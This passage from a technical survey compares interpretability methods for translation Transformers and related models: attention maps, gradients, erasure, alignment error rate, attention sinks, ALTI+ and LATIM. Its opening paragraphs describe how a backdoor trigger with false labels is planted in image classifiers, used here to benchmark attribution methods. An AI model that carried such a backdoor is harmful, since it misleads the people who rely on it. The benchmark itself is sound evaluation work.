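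A backdoor trigger makes it easier to ensure that a model uses the evidence. An attacker adds this pattern to some training examples and gives them a false label, so that the model later predicts that label whenever the pattern appears. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use triggers to test explanations of image classifiers in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. In an image with the trigger, they replace the pixels an explanation ranks highest with those from the clean version. If the explanation locates the trigger, a few replacements should restore the model's prediction for the clean version.

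Yang and colleagues argue that a benchmark should leave the model unchanged, keep its inputs close to the training data, have verifiable answers and use a measure that responds to errors in the scores. Ordinary erasure produces inputs unlike the training data, and retraining on erased inputs changes the model. Yang and colleagues also change the model once, to install the backdoor, and then test explanations of the altered model. Their benchmark therefore shows whether a method can find a trigger, which may be easier than finding the evidence behind an ordinary prediction.

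### Brackets and the look of an attention map

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied a task whose rules are completely known. A Dyck language consists of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". After "[()", the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because "[" is the last unmatched opening bracket. A program can find this bracket by keeping the open brackets in a stack and reading the top one. The intuitive attention map therefore puts most of its weight on the last unmatched opening bracket.

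Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can generate Dyck-language strings of any length without this pattern, using uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight. The information is in the value vectors. Suppose "[" has the value (1, 0), "(" has (0, 1) and ")" has (0, −1). Over "[()", the uniform average is (1/3, 0). The round brackets cancel out, leaving a vector that identifies "[" as unmatched. The full construction also encodes how deeply each bracket is nested, so the feed-forward network can identify the last unmatched bracket.

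Wen and colleagues consider two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. Under mild conditions, such a network can be optimal at every length only if the contributions of matching brackets cancel. Inserting matched pairs into a text should never change which closing bracket comes next. If the contributions of each pair did not cancel, they would add up as more pairs were inserted and eventually outweigh the contribution of the unmatched bracket, so the network could no longer identify it. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, and most of them do not resemble a stack.

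Ordinary training also produced very different patterns. Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer networks with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all achieved at least 97% accuracy on texts like those in training. They measured the difference between two attention maps by summing the squared differences between their weights. On one test text, the average difference between networks was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random maps. The difference fell to 0.24 when the first layer could pass on only type and depth, so the architecture can make the patterns much more consistent.

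These are tiny networks trained on an artificial language, and Wen and colleagues do not claim that sensible patterns never appear. The networks also did much worse on texts about 16 times as long as those in training, so they had not fully learned the rules. Training them to make matched brackets cancel improved their accuracy on long texts. That property also involves the value vectors, so a reader cannot see it in the attention map.

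A sensible-looking map is therefore weak evidence that a model works as the map suggests, and a strange one is weak evidence that the model ignores the relevant token. Norm-weighted attention would not help in the three-bracket example, because all three value vectors have the same length, but an intervention would. Changing "[" to "(" changes the correct next bracket from "]" to ")". The network with uniform attention changes its prediction to match, but its attention map stays exactly the same.

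## Word alignment in translation: attention against gradients and erasure

A word alignment links the words of a translation to the source words they translate. Statistical translation systems depended on these links, but neural networks learn to translate without them. Even so, the attention map of Bahdanau and colleagues looks like a word alignment, and researchers have often read later maps as if they were alignments. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) shows a system that puts a high weight on "is" when it writes the German *ist*, although nobody trained it to align words.

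Comparing attention with human alignments measures plausibility, because a human link shows only which word a person would use. The statistical programs fast-align and GIZA++ serve as baselines. They learn from a large collection of translated sentences which words tend to translate each other, without using the neural network under test.

### Alignment error rate

Annotators mark two kinds of link. A sure link joins words that clearly translate each other, while a possible link covers ambiguous cases such as idioms, free translations and function words without a counterpart. Every sure link also counts as possible. If S is the set of sure links, P the set of possible links and A the set under test, the alignment error rate is

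AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars count links. An AER of 0 is perfect, and most papers multiply the result by 100.

The German sentence *Sie schläft zu Hause* translates as "She sleeps at home". Annotators might mark three sure links: "She" with *Sie*, "sleeps" with *schläft* and "home" with *Hause*. Because *zu Hause* is an idiom, they might add three possible links: "at" with *zu*, "at" with *Hause* and "home" with *zu*. S, the set of sure links, then has three links, and P, which also includes the sure links, has six. The usual way to turn an attention map into links is to take the source word with the largest weight for each translated word.

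| Link taken from attention | Sure | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| "She" – *Sie* | Yes | Yes |
| "sleeps" – *Hause* | No | No |
| "at" – *zu* | No | Yes |
| "home" – *Hause* | Yes | Yes |

Two of the four links are sure and three are possible, so the AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 3), or about 29%. Linking "sleeps" to *schläft* would bring it to 0. If the only mistake were linking "at" to *Sie*, the AER would be 14%, because "at" has no sure link that the alignment could miss.

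Taking the largest weight links every translated word to a source word, even when the annotators left the translated word unlinked. In those cases, any source word the method picks counts as an error.

Tokens may be pieces of words, so an experimenter also needs a rule for linking whole words. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, link two words if any piece of one is linked to any piece of the other. Researchers often merge the links from two systems that translate in opposite directions, which usually lowers the error. The figures below are for a single direction unless the text mentions merging.

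### Forced and free decoding

Human annotators link words in a source sentence to words in a reference translation, but a network may translate the sentence differently. In forced decoding, the experimenter feeds the network the reference translation word by word and scores the source words for each reference word, whether or not the network would have chosen it. In free decoding, the network writes its own translation and the experimenter scores the source words for each word it produces.

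Forced decoding can lead experimenters to compare an explanation with the wrong word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, give the example of a German speech that opens with *Herr Kommissar*. The reference translation begins with "Commissioner", but their network gave "Mr" a higher probability. Attention to *Herr* would make sense for "Mr", but experimenters have to compare it with the links for "Commissioner". Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, found that AER generally fell as the network gave the reference word a higher probability.

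Free decoding avoids this mismatch, but the new translation has no human-annotated links. Ding and colleagues considered annotation too costly and used an automatic aligner instead. They ran it in both directions, treating links found both times as sure and the rest as possible. A method can therefore score well by repeating the aligner's mistakes. The task also becomes easier, because the networks' own translations were often more literal than the human ones.

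### Erasure against attention

Li and colleagues tested attention and erasure on a Transformer with six decoder layers. For erasure, they replaced the embedding of each source word in turn with zeros, and linked each translated word to the source word whose removal lowered its probability most. For attention, they summed the weights of all the heads in a layer and chose the source word with the largest total.

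They also included a baseline that uses no neural network. It links each translated word to the source word with which it has the highest pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur in paired sentences than chance would predict. If attention captures alignment, it should at least do better than this baseline. The table gives the results for German to English under forced decoding.

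| Method | AER |
|---|---|
| Attention, mean of the six layers' error rates | 74.59 |
| Attention, best layer | 53.98 |
| Word co-occurrence | 52.95 |
| Erasure | 42.81 |
| fast-align | 26.58 |

No layer of attention beat the co-occurrence counts. The error rates were 88, 72, 57, 54, 82 and 94 from the first layer to the last. Li and colleagues suggest that the lower layers are still building a representation of each word, while attention in the upper layers relates to phrases and larger units of meaning.

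Attention did better in other models. In a single-layer German-to-English Transformer, its AER was 48.55, and in the first layer of a two-layer model it was 45.37. For Chinese to English, attention in three of the six layers beat the co-occurrence baseline of 65.66. The best of these layers reached 45.22, which was worse than erasure's 41.77.

Erasure's good results did not depend on replacing the source word with zeros. Li and colleagues also replaced it with random words and averaged the results. On Chinese to English, the AER was 44.92 with one random word and 41.73 with 50, almost the same as a single run with zeros. They suggest that zeros work well because training with dropout, which randomly sets values in the network to zero, had already prepared it for them.

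Erasure did even better on translations the network had written itself. Li and colleagues hand-aligned 200 of these from the Chinese-to-English test, and erasure had an error rate of 20.44, compared with 25.23 for fast-align. Under forced decoding on the same language pair, fast-align had the lower error rate, 36.57 compared with 41.77 for erasure. The error rates are not comparable between the two tests because the English sentences differ, but the change in ranking suggests that forced decoding understates how well erasure recovers the word links in a network's own translations. Li and colleagues did not report results for attention on these 200 sentences.

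### Words that depend on the translation so far

A translation network also uses the words it has already produced, called the target prefix. Li and colleagues measured the prefix's influence by erasing each of its words in the same way as the source words. They classed a translated word as source-driven if erasing a source word affected it most, and as prefix-driven if erasing a prefix word did. About 70% of translated words were source-driven.

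| Method, German to English | Source-driven words | Prefix-driven words |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 33.86 | 65.24 |
| fast-align | 22.56 | 38.48 |

Prefix-driven words were harder for fast-align too, so some of the difference comes from the words themselves, many of which are function words with no obvious counterpart. But the gap is about 31 points for erasure and 16 for fast-align. Part of erasure's larger gap comes from how Li and colleagues formed the groups. A word is more likely to count as prefix-driven when every source word has a small effect, and choosing the largest of several small effects is unreliable.

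In one example from Li and colleagues, a Chinese sentence is translated as "Zheng He is a world famous navigator". The annotators left "a" unlinked, but erasing source words linked it to the Chinese for "navigator". When Li and colleagues compared the effect of the English words already produced, they could attribute "a" to the preceding "is" instead. The same analysis helps explain why the network translated the character for "He" as a name, though it usually means "and". The surname "Zheng", which the network had just produced, helped it avoid the usual translation.

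Alignment error rate (AER) counts only links to source words, so it cannot score an explanation that credits the target prefix. In the speech that begins *Herr Kommissar*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the network predicted "gentlemen" largely from the prefix, especially "ladies". A faithful method would give most of the credit to "ladies", but an experimenter computing AER still has to align "gentlemen" with a German word.

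### Gradients against attention in three architectures

Ding and colleagues compared attention with gradients in a recurrent network, a Transformer and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words with sliding filters. For the Transformer, they averaged attention over the heads of the last layer. They computed gradient times input with and without SmoothGrad, which used 30 noisy copies of each sentence, and also tested the older absolute-gradient formula. The table gives AER for German to English under forced decoding.

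| Method | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention averaged over noisy copies | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Gradient times input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| Absolute gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Absolute gradient with SmoothGrad | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |

SmoothGrad with gradient times input beat attention in all three networks in each of the six translation directions that Ding and colleagues tried. In the convolutional network, it also did slightly better than fast-align, which scored 28.4 on these sentences. The network had therefore learned good alignments that its attention map did not show. The 36.4 for the Transformer may make the method look slightly better than it is, because Ding and colleagues chose the noise settings on 30 sentences from that test set. They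 used the same settings for the other networks and languages.

Without smoothing, gradient times input failed badly in the Transformer. Ding and colleagues attribute this to strong non-linearity almost everywhere in the network, which makes the gradient at the exact input unrepresentative. In one sentence, *wir* ("we") had a very low score for the English word "we" before smoothing and the highest score afterwards. Smoothing with too little noise left the scores close to the original ones, and too much noise made the links almost random.

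The sign of the score seems to be part of the problem. The absolute gradient scored 51.1 in the same Transformer without smoothing, and smoothing brought both formulas to 36.4. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the correct source word can easily get a negative score at the exact input, and it is then not chosen by the rule that picks the highest score. With an absolute value, the word can still be chosen. Layer normalisation may also contribute, since Ali and colleagues later proved that gradient-times-input scores nearly cancel across it.

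As a control, Ding and colleagues averaged attention over the same noisy copies to check that noise alone did not produce the improvement. This raised the alignment error rate (AER) in 14 of the 18 combinations of network and translation direction. Smoothing corrects for an unrepresentative slope, an error that attention weights don't have because they are not slopes. If a head puts most of its weight on the wrong word in every noisy copy, the average will too. Ding and colleagues also found that the Transformer spread its attention over fewer words than the convolutional network did but had a higher AER, which means that much of its attention was concentrated on the wrong words.

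How much worse attention performs depends heavily on which layers the experimenter reads. The table lists results for German-to-English Transformers under forced decoding, including two from *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

| Study | Attention weights used | AER |
|---|---|---|
| Zenkel and colleagues | Average over all layers and heads | 66.5 |
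| Li and colleagues | Best of six layers | 54.0 |
| Ding and colleagues | Last layer | 53.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Average over all layers | 40.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Next-to-last layer | 33.3 |

In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, next-to-last-layer attention beat SmoothGrad (36.4) and erasure (38.1). Across six translation directions, it beat erasure every time and SmoothGrad five times. This comparison may favour attention. The layer was chosen using an earlier study that had scored every layer against human-annotated links, which a user without annotations could not do. The SmoothGrad figures also match those of Ding and colleagues to the decimal, so they probably come from a separately trained network. Even so, these results show that gradients do not always align words better than attention does, although Ding and colleagues showed that they beat last-layer attention.

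### One set of weights for every candidate word

Ding and colleagues defended gradients by pointing out that attention weights cannot depend on the word the network is about to choose. The German sentence *Gestern regnete es* could become "Yesterday it rained" or "It rained yesterday". The first English word should be linked to *Gestern* in one translation and to *es* in the other. But "Yesterday" and "It" have the same attention weights, so if *Gestern* has the largest weight, both words are linked to it. Gradients and erasure can distinguish between the candidates because they measure how each candidate's probability responds to a small change in a source word's representation or to the word's removal.

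The argument holds at every layer of a Transformer. Each head computes one set of weights per step, and the network outputs a word only after the last layer. The weights may still be related to that word, since the input to a later layer can already encode a candidate.

Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, measured how early the next word becomes identifiable. They passed the output of each decoder layer through a trained linear map and then the network's own final classifier. For English to German, this predicted the correct next word 13.7% of the time from the decoder's embeddings, 34.1% after the third layer, 55.0% after the fourth, 66.1% after the fifth and 70.8% after the sixth. The next word can therefore already be predicted from the input to the sixth layer's attention about two-thirds of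 the time, compared with about one-fifth of the time for the second layer.

If a tentative choice of word guides attention, later layers should align better. *On the Sub-Layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found roughly this pattern in English-to-German and English-to-Chinese models. The lower layers gathered context from many source words and aligned poorly, while the fifth of six layers had the lowest alignment error rate (AER), below 40. Removing the self-attention that brings in the target prefix raised the English-to-German AER from 37 to 54, so the prefix helps attention find the right source word. But the last two layers had very high error rates in the six-layer models of Li and colleagues, so an early choice of word does not guarantee good alignment.

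Another way to test the argument is to reveal the output word to the attention mechanism, as Peter, Nix and Ney (2017) did with a recurrent network in *Generating Alignments using Target Foresight in Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*. At first the network encoded the word itself in the attention weights, which made them useless as alignments. Peter and colleagues then trained the network normally, froze its encoder and decoder, and continued training with the word revealed. The AER fell from 38.1 to 33.9 for links merged from both directions.

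Zenkel and colleagues obtained a gain of similar size in a Transformer. They added a layer that had to predict the next word using only the source information that its attention passed on. This layer's attention had an AER of 31.5, against 66.5 for the average of the original attention weights. They then adjusted the new weights in three small steps to make the reference word more probable, which reduced the AER to 26.6. The same adjustment from random weights gave an AER of 65.9, so knowing the reference word helped only when the starting weights were already reasonable.

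Revealing the word improved alignment by four or five points in both studies. Most of the improvement in the Transformer came from making the attention layer rely on the source, although the new layer also differed from the original layers in other ways.

In free decoding, the network chooses the words to be explained, so the mismatch between the weights and the word should matter less. In the convolutional network of Ding and colleagues, the AER of attention fell from 38.5 under forced decoding to 27.4 under free decoding. In the Transformer, it fell only from 53.4 to 50.2, while that of SmoothGrad fell from 36.4 to 26.6. The two settings use different reference links, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that this mismatch is not the main reason why last-layer attention in the Transformer aligns words badly. Alignment also depends on what the attended positions contribute and which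 word each row of the map represents. Kobayashi and colleagues lowered the AER by using value norms, and Chen and colleagues lowered it by reading the weights one step later.

### What agreement with annotators measures

The fast-align results show most clearly that AER does not measure faithfulness. Fast-align had an AER of 26.58, lower than every method Li and colleagues applied to their German-to-English network, but its alignments contain no information about that network.

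Li and colleagues had a related problem with another method, a separate alignment model trained on the Transformer's internal vectors with fast-align's links as the correct answers. Under forced decoding from German to English, this model did better than erasure, scoring 39.25 against 42.81 (lower scores are better). It did worse on 200 translations that the Chinese-to-English network had produced itself, scoring 29.77 against 20.44. Li and colleagues warn that the model's links resemble those of fast-align and could therefore mislead someone trying to understand the network.

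AER can also penalise a correct account of influence. In one example from Ding and colleagues, the German sentence contains *nur* ("only"), which the reference translation leaves out. The absolute gradient gave *nur* a high score for the English word "should", while their signed score was strongly negative, meaning that *nur* counted against "should". Both scores indicate that *nur* mattered, but annotators link only words that translate each other, so AER penalises an unsigned method here for reporting a real influence.

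Ding and colleagues doubt that word alignment is a good benchmark for methods like theirs. A wrong link may arise because the network never learned the correspondence, because the explanation failed to recover it, or because the correct link is ambiguous. They could not separate these causes, and they suggest simpler tasks with clear answers, such as subject-verb agreement.

Wrong links can still be informative about the network. Li and colleagues found that, under forced decoding from Chinese to English, the network's first choice differed from the reference word 35% of the time when erasure gave the right link and 49% of the time when it gave a wrong one. They interpret wrong alignment as a likely cause of translation errors, but the comparison does not rule out that difficult words cause both.

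Alignment error rate (AER) was a doubtful guide to the usefulness of alignments even in statistical translation systems, which depended on them. Fraser and Marcu report in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation* that dozens of papers over five years had failed to show that a significantly lower AER led to better translations.

For some applications, a plausible alignment is all the user needs. A program that copies formatting from a source sentence to its translation has to find the matching words, whether or not the network used them. Attention in language models still serves such purposes. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. It uses attention to decide which draft words to accept. The designers scored every head by how often the source word it attended to most matched an alignment produced by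 another language model, and kept the best eight heads for each language pair. In a sample of 78 texts, 81% of the attention for draft words went to parts of the prompt outside the source sentence, so the system uses only the weights on the source.

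## Why attention misaligns words, and what corrects it

Two patterns account for much of the poor word alignment in the translation Transformer's attention maps. In the lower decoder layers, a row of the map usually matches a different word from the one experimenters labelled it with. In many rows, the largest weight falls on the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop, which contribute almost nothing.

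### The one-step shift

At each step, a decoder takes the word it has just produced as input and predicts the next one, so each row of its encoder-decoder attention map corresponds to both an input word and an output word. Earlier studies labelled the row with the output word. That label suits only the later layers, because heads in the earlier layers attend to the source word that the input word translates, as in the *ein Schüler* example from Kobayashi and colleagues.

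The table shows an idealised decoder translating *Sie schläft zu Hause* as "She sleeps at home".

| Input word | Output word | Largest weight, early layer | Largest weight, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | "She" | End marker | *Sie* |
| "She" | "sleeps" | *Sie* | *schläft* |
| "sleeps" | "at" | *schläft* | *zu* |
| "at" | "home" | *zu* | *Hause* |
| "home" | End marker | *Hause* | End marker |

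Labelling the early layer's rows with the output words links "sleeps" to *Sie*, "at" to *schläft* and "home" to *zu*. The annotation used earlier for this sentence includes only the last of these, as a possible link, so the alignment error rate (AER) is 83%. Labelling the same rows with the input words gives four correct links and an AER of 0. For the late layer, the two results are reversed.

The likely reason is that the decoder's residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the input word, only gradually comes to represent the output word. Chen and colleagues trained a small network for each layer to map the decoder's vectors back to word embeddings, then checked whether the nearest embedding in the sentence was the right one. They recovered the input word more than 98% of the time at every layer, but the output word at most 83.5% of the time, and least often in the lower layers.

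The division between layers develops during training. In the German-to-English model that Chen and colleagues followed, layers 3 and 4 first learned to align the input word, while layers 5 and 6 learned to align the output word. As the translations improved, layer 4 shifted towards aligning the output word, and layers 1 and 2 began to align the input word.

### How much the shift and the norms each contribute

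Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English Transformer with six decoder layers from five random starting points and extracted links under forced decoding. They counted a word as unlinked if its largest score fell on the end marker. The table gives the AER of the best layer, averaged over the five runs, for their main model with four heads per layer and a second model with eight.

| Model | Row labelled with | Raw attention | Norm-weighted attention |
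|---|---|---|---|
| Four heads | Output word | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Four heads | Input word | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Eight heads | Output word | 49.3 | 43.4 |
| Eight heads | Input word | 38.7 | 26.3 |

In the four-head model, the shift lowers the AER by 17.9 points with raw attention and by 16.4 with norms. Adding the norms lowers it by 6.3 points without the shift and by 4.8 with it. The shift therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total 22.7-point improvement. Even without norms, shifted attention has a lower AER than SmoothGrad, which scores 36.4.

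The eight-head model improves by about the same total, but the shift's share of that improvement is less clear, because the shift adds 10.6 points with raw attention and 17.1 with norms. Results with shifted raw attention also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, against 1.9 with norms. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a model with more heads may have more that do not align words, which would add noise to the raw weights.

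The shift improves attention maps in layers that align the input word and worsens them in layers that align the output word. Averaged over all six layers of the four-head model, the AER of raw attention barely changes, from 68.4 before the shift to 68.5 after it. The best layer moves from the fourth or fifth to the second.

Some of the gain also comes from the test itself. Under forced decoding, the input is always the reference word, even when the network predicted a different one, as in the speech where it predicted "Mr" instead of "Commissioner". Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the shifted reading an advantage.

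### Choosing a layer without annotations

Finding the layer with the lowest alignment error rate (AER) requires human-annotated word links. Kobayashi and colleagues tried choosing the layer with the largest average norm-weighted attention, which doesn't require them. This gave an AER of 25.0 with the shift, as good as the best layer, but 83.0 without it. They did not explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues used agreement between two networks instead. They trained one six-layer network to translate from German to English and another from English to German, then extracted shifted links from every layer. For each of the 36 pairs of layers, one from each network, they calculated the AER of one layer's links, treating the other's as correct. The third layers of the two networks agreed best, with an AER of 34.2.

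The human links confirmed the choice of the third layer. For German to English, the shifted AER from the first layer to the sixth was 31.5, 22.7, 20.9, 55.7, 80.5 and 81.5. The third layer alone aligns words well, but averaging the weights of all six layers gave an AER of 54.7 because the upper layers align words poorly. Two networks could agree on the same mistakes, but the method also selected the third layer for the French and Romanian models.

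Shifted attention in the third layer had an alignment error rate (AER) of 20.9, compared with 33.3 for unshifted attention in the next-to-last layer. After the links from both directions were merged, the shift lowered the AER by 7.0 to 10.2 points for German, French and Romanian, each paired with English. For Chinese and English, it lowered the merged AER from 28.9 to 20.2, but GIZA++ did better, at 18.5.

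Better alignment brought a smaller gain when it was used in translation. Chen and colleagues had a translation program insert dictionary terms whenever attention linked the current word to a source word in the dictionary. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. For German to English, BLEU was 32.3 without the dictionary, 33.7 with the dictionary and unshifted attention, and 34.3 with the dictionary and shifted attention. For English to German, shifting attention raised BLEU from 26.5 to 26.8, which was not a significant difference.

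### Weight on the end of the sentence

The norms help because they discount tokens that receive much attention but supply little content. Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined these tokens in a network of the same design as the four-head model. In the best layer, 60.6% of the alignment errors came from words whose largest weight fell on the end marker or the final punctuation mark. With the shifted reading, the share was 38.7%. These words included ordinary words, words with no direct counterpart in the source, and the later pieces of words that the tokeniser had split.

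The end marker's value vectors had near-zero length in every head, like those of BERT's separator token. The end marker usually had this role across five training runs, but in one run the final punctuation mark had it instead. Which token becomes the sink therefore seems to vary by chance between training runs.

In a translation decoder, such a sink regulates how much the source contributes. The layer adds the output of encoder-decoder attention to a residual vector that carries information from the target prefix. Suppose the residual vector has length 5, the value vectors of the ordinary source words also have length 5 and all point the same way, and the end marker's value vector is zero. If the end marker receives 10% of the attention, the source adds a vector of length 4.5, nearly as long as the residual. If it receives 90%, the source adds a vector of length only 0.5, so the sum comes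 mostly from the prefix.

To check that the prefix mattered in such cases, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added slight noise to the embeddings of the source and, separately, of the prefix, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. They also computed gradients with respect to the prefix. In their example sentence, the network split the surname "Burtone" into three pieces. It predicted the first almost entirely from the source, and each later piece from both the source and the piece before it. "By" depended mainly on "begin", and "for" on "thanking". Words that depended heavily on the prefix also had large attention weights on the final tokens.

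Over the whole test set, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that these tokens received more than half of the attention for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, 24% of nouns, 12.4% of verbs, 9.4% of determiners, 6.8% of numerals and 4.5% of auxiliary verbs. These rates only partly support their conclusion that function words are more prone to this, because determiners and auxiliary verbs are also function words and had lower rates than nouns and verbs. How predictable a word is from the preceding words may matter more than its grammatical class.

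On this account, many alignment errors are informative. A bright cell under the end marker doesn't reliably show which source word "for" translates, but it is a reasonable sign that the network drew on "thanking". The evidence for this account is still mostly correlational. A direct test would block attention to the final tokens while the network runs, forcing it to take in more of the source, and record which predictions change.

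Ferrando and Costa-jussà did set these weights to zero when extracting links, then chose the largest remaining weight. They also tried averaging the heads in proportion to the size of their gradients, so that heads with more influence on the output counted for more. The table compares their results with those of Kobayashi and colleagues.

| Score | AER, output word | AER, input word |
|---|---|---|
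| Raw attention | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Heads weighted by gradient | 47.6 | 27.1 |
| Final tokens masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Both masking and head weighting | 38.5 | 22.1 |

Masking two tokens works slightly better than measuring the length of every vector, which suggests that norms improve alignment largely by reducing the influence of the final tokens. The result also shows that the network often gives its next-largest weight to the right source word even when most of its attention is on a sink. Published error rates may differ partly because researchers treat the end marker differently, since Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had left it out.

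### What the shifted reading explains

Ferrando and Costa-jussà used the unshifted reading for their analysis, despite its higher AER. They object that the shifted reading shows how closely the network matches the input word to a source word, and so explains less about the output. When the decoder takes "sleeps" as input, attention to *schläft* identifies the German word that "sleeps" translates. But the network computes those weights after it has produced "sleeps", so they cannot have influenced that output.

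Ding and colleagues objected that attention weights cannot depend on a word the network has not yet chosen. Shifted weights can, because they are computed after the word is chosen. This makes them better alignments, but they don't explain the choice any better.

Shifted weights could still help explain the following word. Matching "sleeps" to *schläft* might help the network track its position in the German sentence and move on to *zu*. To test this, an experimenter could replace the value vector of *schläft* in the early layers with that of another verb, only at the step after "sleeps", and see whether the probability of "at" changes. To test whether the links are at least a good proxy for the reasons behind "sleeps", the experimenter could instead erase each German word in turn before the network generates "sleeps" and compare the effects with the shifted link. This comparison would be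 most useful where human annotators and erasure disagree. AER cannot answer either question, because it compares both methods only with the annotators' alignments.

Experiments that remove whole heads from language models have answered part of the objection. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of heads that map source words to their translations. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads chosen at random had little effect. The heads therefore matter for translation, but this does not show that the source word with the most attention in a given row was the reason for a given output.

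Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Translation Heads* that it also leaves open what the heads' outputs represent. They started with patching instead of attention maps. Their clean prompt contained five example translations, and their corrupted prompt replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the same language. They then restored each head's average output from clean prompts, one head at a time, to measure how much it helped recover the correct next word. Only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total. Using a second set of prompts with examples in mixed languages, they found a mostly different group of heads that carry the choice of language.

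A study can also combine the two kinds of evidence by first finding heads through intervention and then reading their attention. *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with path patching, which limits a patch to chosen connections between components. Some of the crucial heads were "source heads", which focus on source-language tokens. Their attention maps describe components already known to affect the translation.

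### ALTI+

Neither reading of an attention map gives the target prefix a score. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, developed a method called ALTI+ that divides credit between the source words and the prefix. It first writes the output y of each attention block as a sum of vectors, one for each position that supplied content and one for the residual path, after accounting for layer normalisation. The contribution of a vector Tⱼ is

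cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Dividing by the total makes the contributions add up to 1.

Suppose the output is (3, 1), the sum of (2, 0) from a source word, (0.1, 0) from the end marker and (0.9, 1) from the residual path. The output has a size of 4. Removing the source word's vector leaves (1, 1), which has a size of 2, so the source word scores 4 − 2 = 2. The end marker scores 0.1 and the residual path 1.9. Dividing by 4 gives shares of 50%, 2.5% and 47.5%, however much attention the end marker received. A vector that points against the output scores zero.

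ALTI+ then divides the residual path's share among the words of the prefix by applying the same calculation to the decoder's self-attention. It combines layers by multiplying matrices, as rollout does, but uses these contributions instead of attention weights. Earlier layers have already moved source content into the prefix positions, so ALTI+ traces that part of the credit back to the source.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the contributions from the fifth of six layers against human links, using the unshifted reading. The AER was 38.8, compared with 41.4 for norm-weighted attention and 47.7 for raw attention. A later version of the norms that includes the residual path and normalisation scored 42.5. The improvement is modest, since masking the final tokens had already reached 39.3. The test covered one layer's contributions, not ALTI+'s scores for the whole network.

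They also found that in almost every layer, the residual path contributed more when the end marker received more attention. This agrees with the earlier account of the sink, but it is partly arithmetic. When the end marker's value is close to zero, giving it more weight shrinks what the source adds, so the residual path's share has to grow.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI+ without human alignments by using hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. They inserted an "unknown word" token into the prefix and selected cases where a reasonable translation (a BLEU score of at least 20) became almost entirely wrong (at most 3). If ALTI+ works, the share it attributes to the source should fall in these cases, and it did. The unfamiliar token itself could have caused some of the drop. Comparing these cases with sentences that the network still translated well despite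 the token would separate the token's effect from that of hallucination.

In a multilingual model, the source's share was much lower when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa than the other way. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a language with little training data may affect the network in the same way as the inserted token did, but they call for further research.

Like rollout, ALTI+ stops before the network turns its last vector into word probabilities, so it gives the same scores for every candidate word. It can show that the network relied mainly on the prefix at some step, but not why the network gave "gentlemen" a higher probability than "colleagues". ALTI+ also leaves out the decoder's feed-forward networks.

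### One layer or the whole model

In the Transformer, one well-chosen layer aligned words far better than an average of all six. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) found something similar in Mamba, a type of language model without attention. Mamba carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. Writing out these updates gives a matrix, called hidden attention, that shows how strongly each earlier token affects the current output. LATIM also estimates the vector that each earlier token contributes, so it can apply norms or the ALTI calculation.

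Pitorro and Treviso trained four Mamba models with 130 or 370 million parameters to translate into English. The table shows the range of alignment error rate (AER) across the models, multiplied by 100. The human-made links are for German, and another alignment program produced the automatic links.

| Method | Layers | Human links | Automatic, German | Automatic, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | Best one | 84–85 | 72–79 | 69–80 |
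| LATIM with norms | Best one | 44–52 | 43–49 | 35–48 |
| LATIM with ALTI | Best one | 51–55 | 47–53 | 38–53 |
| LATIM with ALTI-Logit | All | 63–69 | 60–74 | 62–76 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | All | 47–50 | 65–68 | 65–66 |

Norms from a single layer beat both whole-model methods, but hidden attention from a single layer did worst of all. Using one layer therefore helps only if the score also includes the content that each token supplies. In the Transformer, by contrast, shifted raw attention was already fairly accurate.

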